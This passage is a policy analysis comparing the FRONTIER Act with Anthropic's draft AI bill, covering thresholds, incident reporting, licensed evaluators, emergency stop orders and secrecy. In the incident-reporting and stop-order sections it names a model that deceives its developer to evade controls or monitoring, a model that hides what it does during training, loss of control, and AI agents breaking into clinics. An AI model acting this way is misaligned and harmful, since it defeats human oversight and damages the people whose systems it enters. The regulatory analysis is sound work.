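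This would cover OpenAI at Abilene, which a threshold based on who owns the building would miss. A lab that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still have to report incidents, but it would avoid heavier duties such as an annual audit, because both tiers require revenue. Anthropic's June policy framework handled this better. According to Quartz (2026), it proposed covering models above 10²⁵ operations from companies that either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research and development.

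Another weakness is that officials could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would gradually stop covering those models.

Lawmakers could instead choose companies by what people use their AI for. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the functions AI is taking on in infrastructure, such as managing the power grid. It points out that a failed model at a bank might cause an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

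The FRONTIER Act would not cover a small model that controls a city's pumps, but a threshold based on function would. Such a threshold would also fit the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure, since it depends on what people would lose if the model failed. But it would miss a very capable model that the developer used only internally, even though that model might be the most dangerous one. Function is therefore a good test of which AI systems must be reliable, while computing power, though flawed, is a better test of which developers need safety oversight.

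### Duties for developers and operators

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a critical infrastructure sector that includes AI developers. It wants a CISA task force to audit data centers and work with companies on enforceable standards. The audits would cover physical security, cybersecurity and staff, so a developer such as OpenAI might get new duties to protect its models but none to show that they are safe.

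The FRONTIER Act instead puts most of its duties on developers. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were following it. Operators would have hardly any duties, but an emergency order to a developer would also bind anyone, including an operator, who knew about the order and helped the developer do what it prohibited. If the government ordered OpenAI to suspend a model, Oracle would have to stop running it for OpenAI once it learned of the order. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the order with a little extra training.

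Officials would still need to know which operators to notify. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department and list their owners, offices and contacts, but not the data centers they use. A designation statute could require operators to report which developers rent their largest clusters. In January 2024, the department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained certain large AI models. Combining the operators' reports with the developer registry would let an official find most of the sites where a model might be running.

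### Incidents that a model causes

Americans for Responsible Innovation says that designation would subject the AI sector to CIRCIA, but CISA's proposed rule leaves out harm that a company's models do to others.

The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out
- the developer loses control of a model
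- a catastrophic risk from a model results in actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Members of the public could also send confidential reports, so a hospital that suspected an AI agent had attacked it could report this without waiting for the developer. Large developers would also report every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

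The list would still leave some doubt about whether developers must report ordinary break-ins by AI agents. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that broke into a clinic and did $100,000 of damage would fall far short of that. The developer's duty to report would then depend on whether it had lost control of the agent, and the bill's definitions don't explain what that means. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a report whenever a developer learns that its own model has entered someone else's system without permission.

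The FRONTIER Act's list also would not cover a drone strike on the Abilene data center that left the models unharmed. Such a strike should be reported under an infrastructure rule, so officials would need both kinds of report.

### Access for evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire independent verification organizations licensed by the Commerce Department. These evaluators could see unredacted records, interview staff and use the developer's systems. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not hold back a bad result. The under secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

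Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that licensing evaluators is better than writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change as models do. This is reasonable, since a statute requiring today's tests could soon be outdated.

Anthropic's draft also requires evaluators, but they would certify themselves and register with the Commerce Department. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. Under either bill, developers would choose and pay their evaluators, giving evaluators some reason to please them. The FRONTIER Act at least lets the government revoke a bad evaluator's license. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on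 security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research.

Licensing can't solve the shortage of good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework relied on methods that do not exist yet. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that this is a problem even for a developer that tries hard and gives reviewers access. An evaluator might still notice that a company had skipped a test or ignored a result.

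A designation law could help by requiring data center operators to admit licensed evaluators. Without that requirement, evaluators might need Oracle's permission to check, for example, how OpenAI had isolated a risky model at Abilene.

### Power to stop a model

The biggest difference between the two federal bills is how the government could stop a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
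|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What is the trigger? | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale |
| When must the government justify the order? | In writing when it issues a final order, and at a hearing if the developer asks for one | In court, before it gets the order |
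| Who else may stop a model because of catastrophic risk? | No other federal official | No other agency, and no state legislature or court |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a first order under the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Developers who disobeyed an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. An order could be narrow, for example by banning one use of a model or one group of customers.

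Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide everything "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

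Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended a role for the courts because officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward. He thinks officials already did this with Anthropic's Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

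Both worries are reasonable. The Campbell coal plant orders and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic show why a developer might want a court involved. But a court might take weeks to understand a model that could do serious damage in days. The FRONTIER Act balances these worries better by letting the secretary act quickly and requiring a justification soon afterward. Congress could further reduce the risk of abuse by setting a short deadline for the court to rule.

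Neither bill clearly covers the earlier example of a one-gigawatt training run in which a model learns to hide what it is doing. The FRONTIER Act applies to models still in development, but the secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of catastrophe, and the developer could argue that an unreleased model posed no such risk. It would be easier for the under secretary to order an extra assessment, but only if the developer were large enough to need a licensed evaluator. The assessment would let experts examine the model but would not pause the training.

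The FRONTIER Act would also limit what a designation law could do. Its emergency power would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A designation law could perhaps still let CISA close a data center with dangerously weak security, but not because of the model inside, unless Congress wrote an exception.

### Limits on secrecy

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports. Developers could remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security or public safety, but they would have to explain each removal. If officials thought a developer had cut too much from an evaluator's report, they could ask the under secretary to review the cuts and decide within 30 days.

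The bill would also restrict access to reports. The evaluators' reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, with no end date. Only government staff who needed the incident reports could see them, and the public might see only anonymous totals in a yearly report to Congress. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the full reports, which would give some officials outside Washington a chance to notice if the Commerce Department ignored a problem.

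Congress could copy a practice from METR's pilot study. In its report, METR states that, except where noted, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. The law could require evaluators to make a similar statement, or to say that the hidden material would change a reader's mind. Readers would then have some idea of how far to trust the public version.

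Designation could also strengthen a developer's claim that its safety tests are protected information. The recommendations from Americans for Responsible Innovation include more sharing of threat information but no limit on what becomes secret. A designation statute should explicitly deny that protection to tests of what a model could do to other people, though dangerous technical details could still be left out of the published version.

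### One law or two?

Congress could also use designation for security and AI law for safety. CISA would protect data centers against hackers, drones and power failures, while the Commerce Department or another agency would oversee developers. Each agency could hire experts in its own field, and building security plans would not have to cover model testing. The two sets of rules could also have different thresholds, so a modest data center that serves hospitals could get protection without its owner having to answer for catastrophic AI risks.

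Separate laws for data centers and AI developers would need a few linking provisions. The theft of a model's weights is both a security failure and a safety emergency, so one report should reach both agencies. Data center operators would also have to obey stop orders against their tenants and let evaluators in. These provisions would be much easier to write than a single statute that made Oracle responsible for OpenAI's models.

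The advantage of a single law is that a company can't easily take the benefits of designation while avoiding the duties. Congress could get much the same effect from two laws by limiting those benefits to sites whose main tenants comply with the AI law.

Another risk is that Congress would override state laws before it had built a strong federal system. Both bills would override state rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace them with similar federal duties that officials could update. Hashim points out that Anthropic's draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would require another act of Congress. Cimino has said that Anthropic wants states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

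Congress has passed neither kind of law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said that a Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
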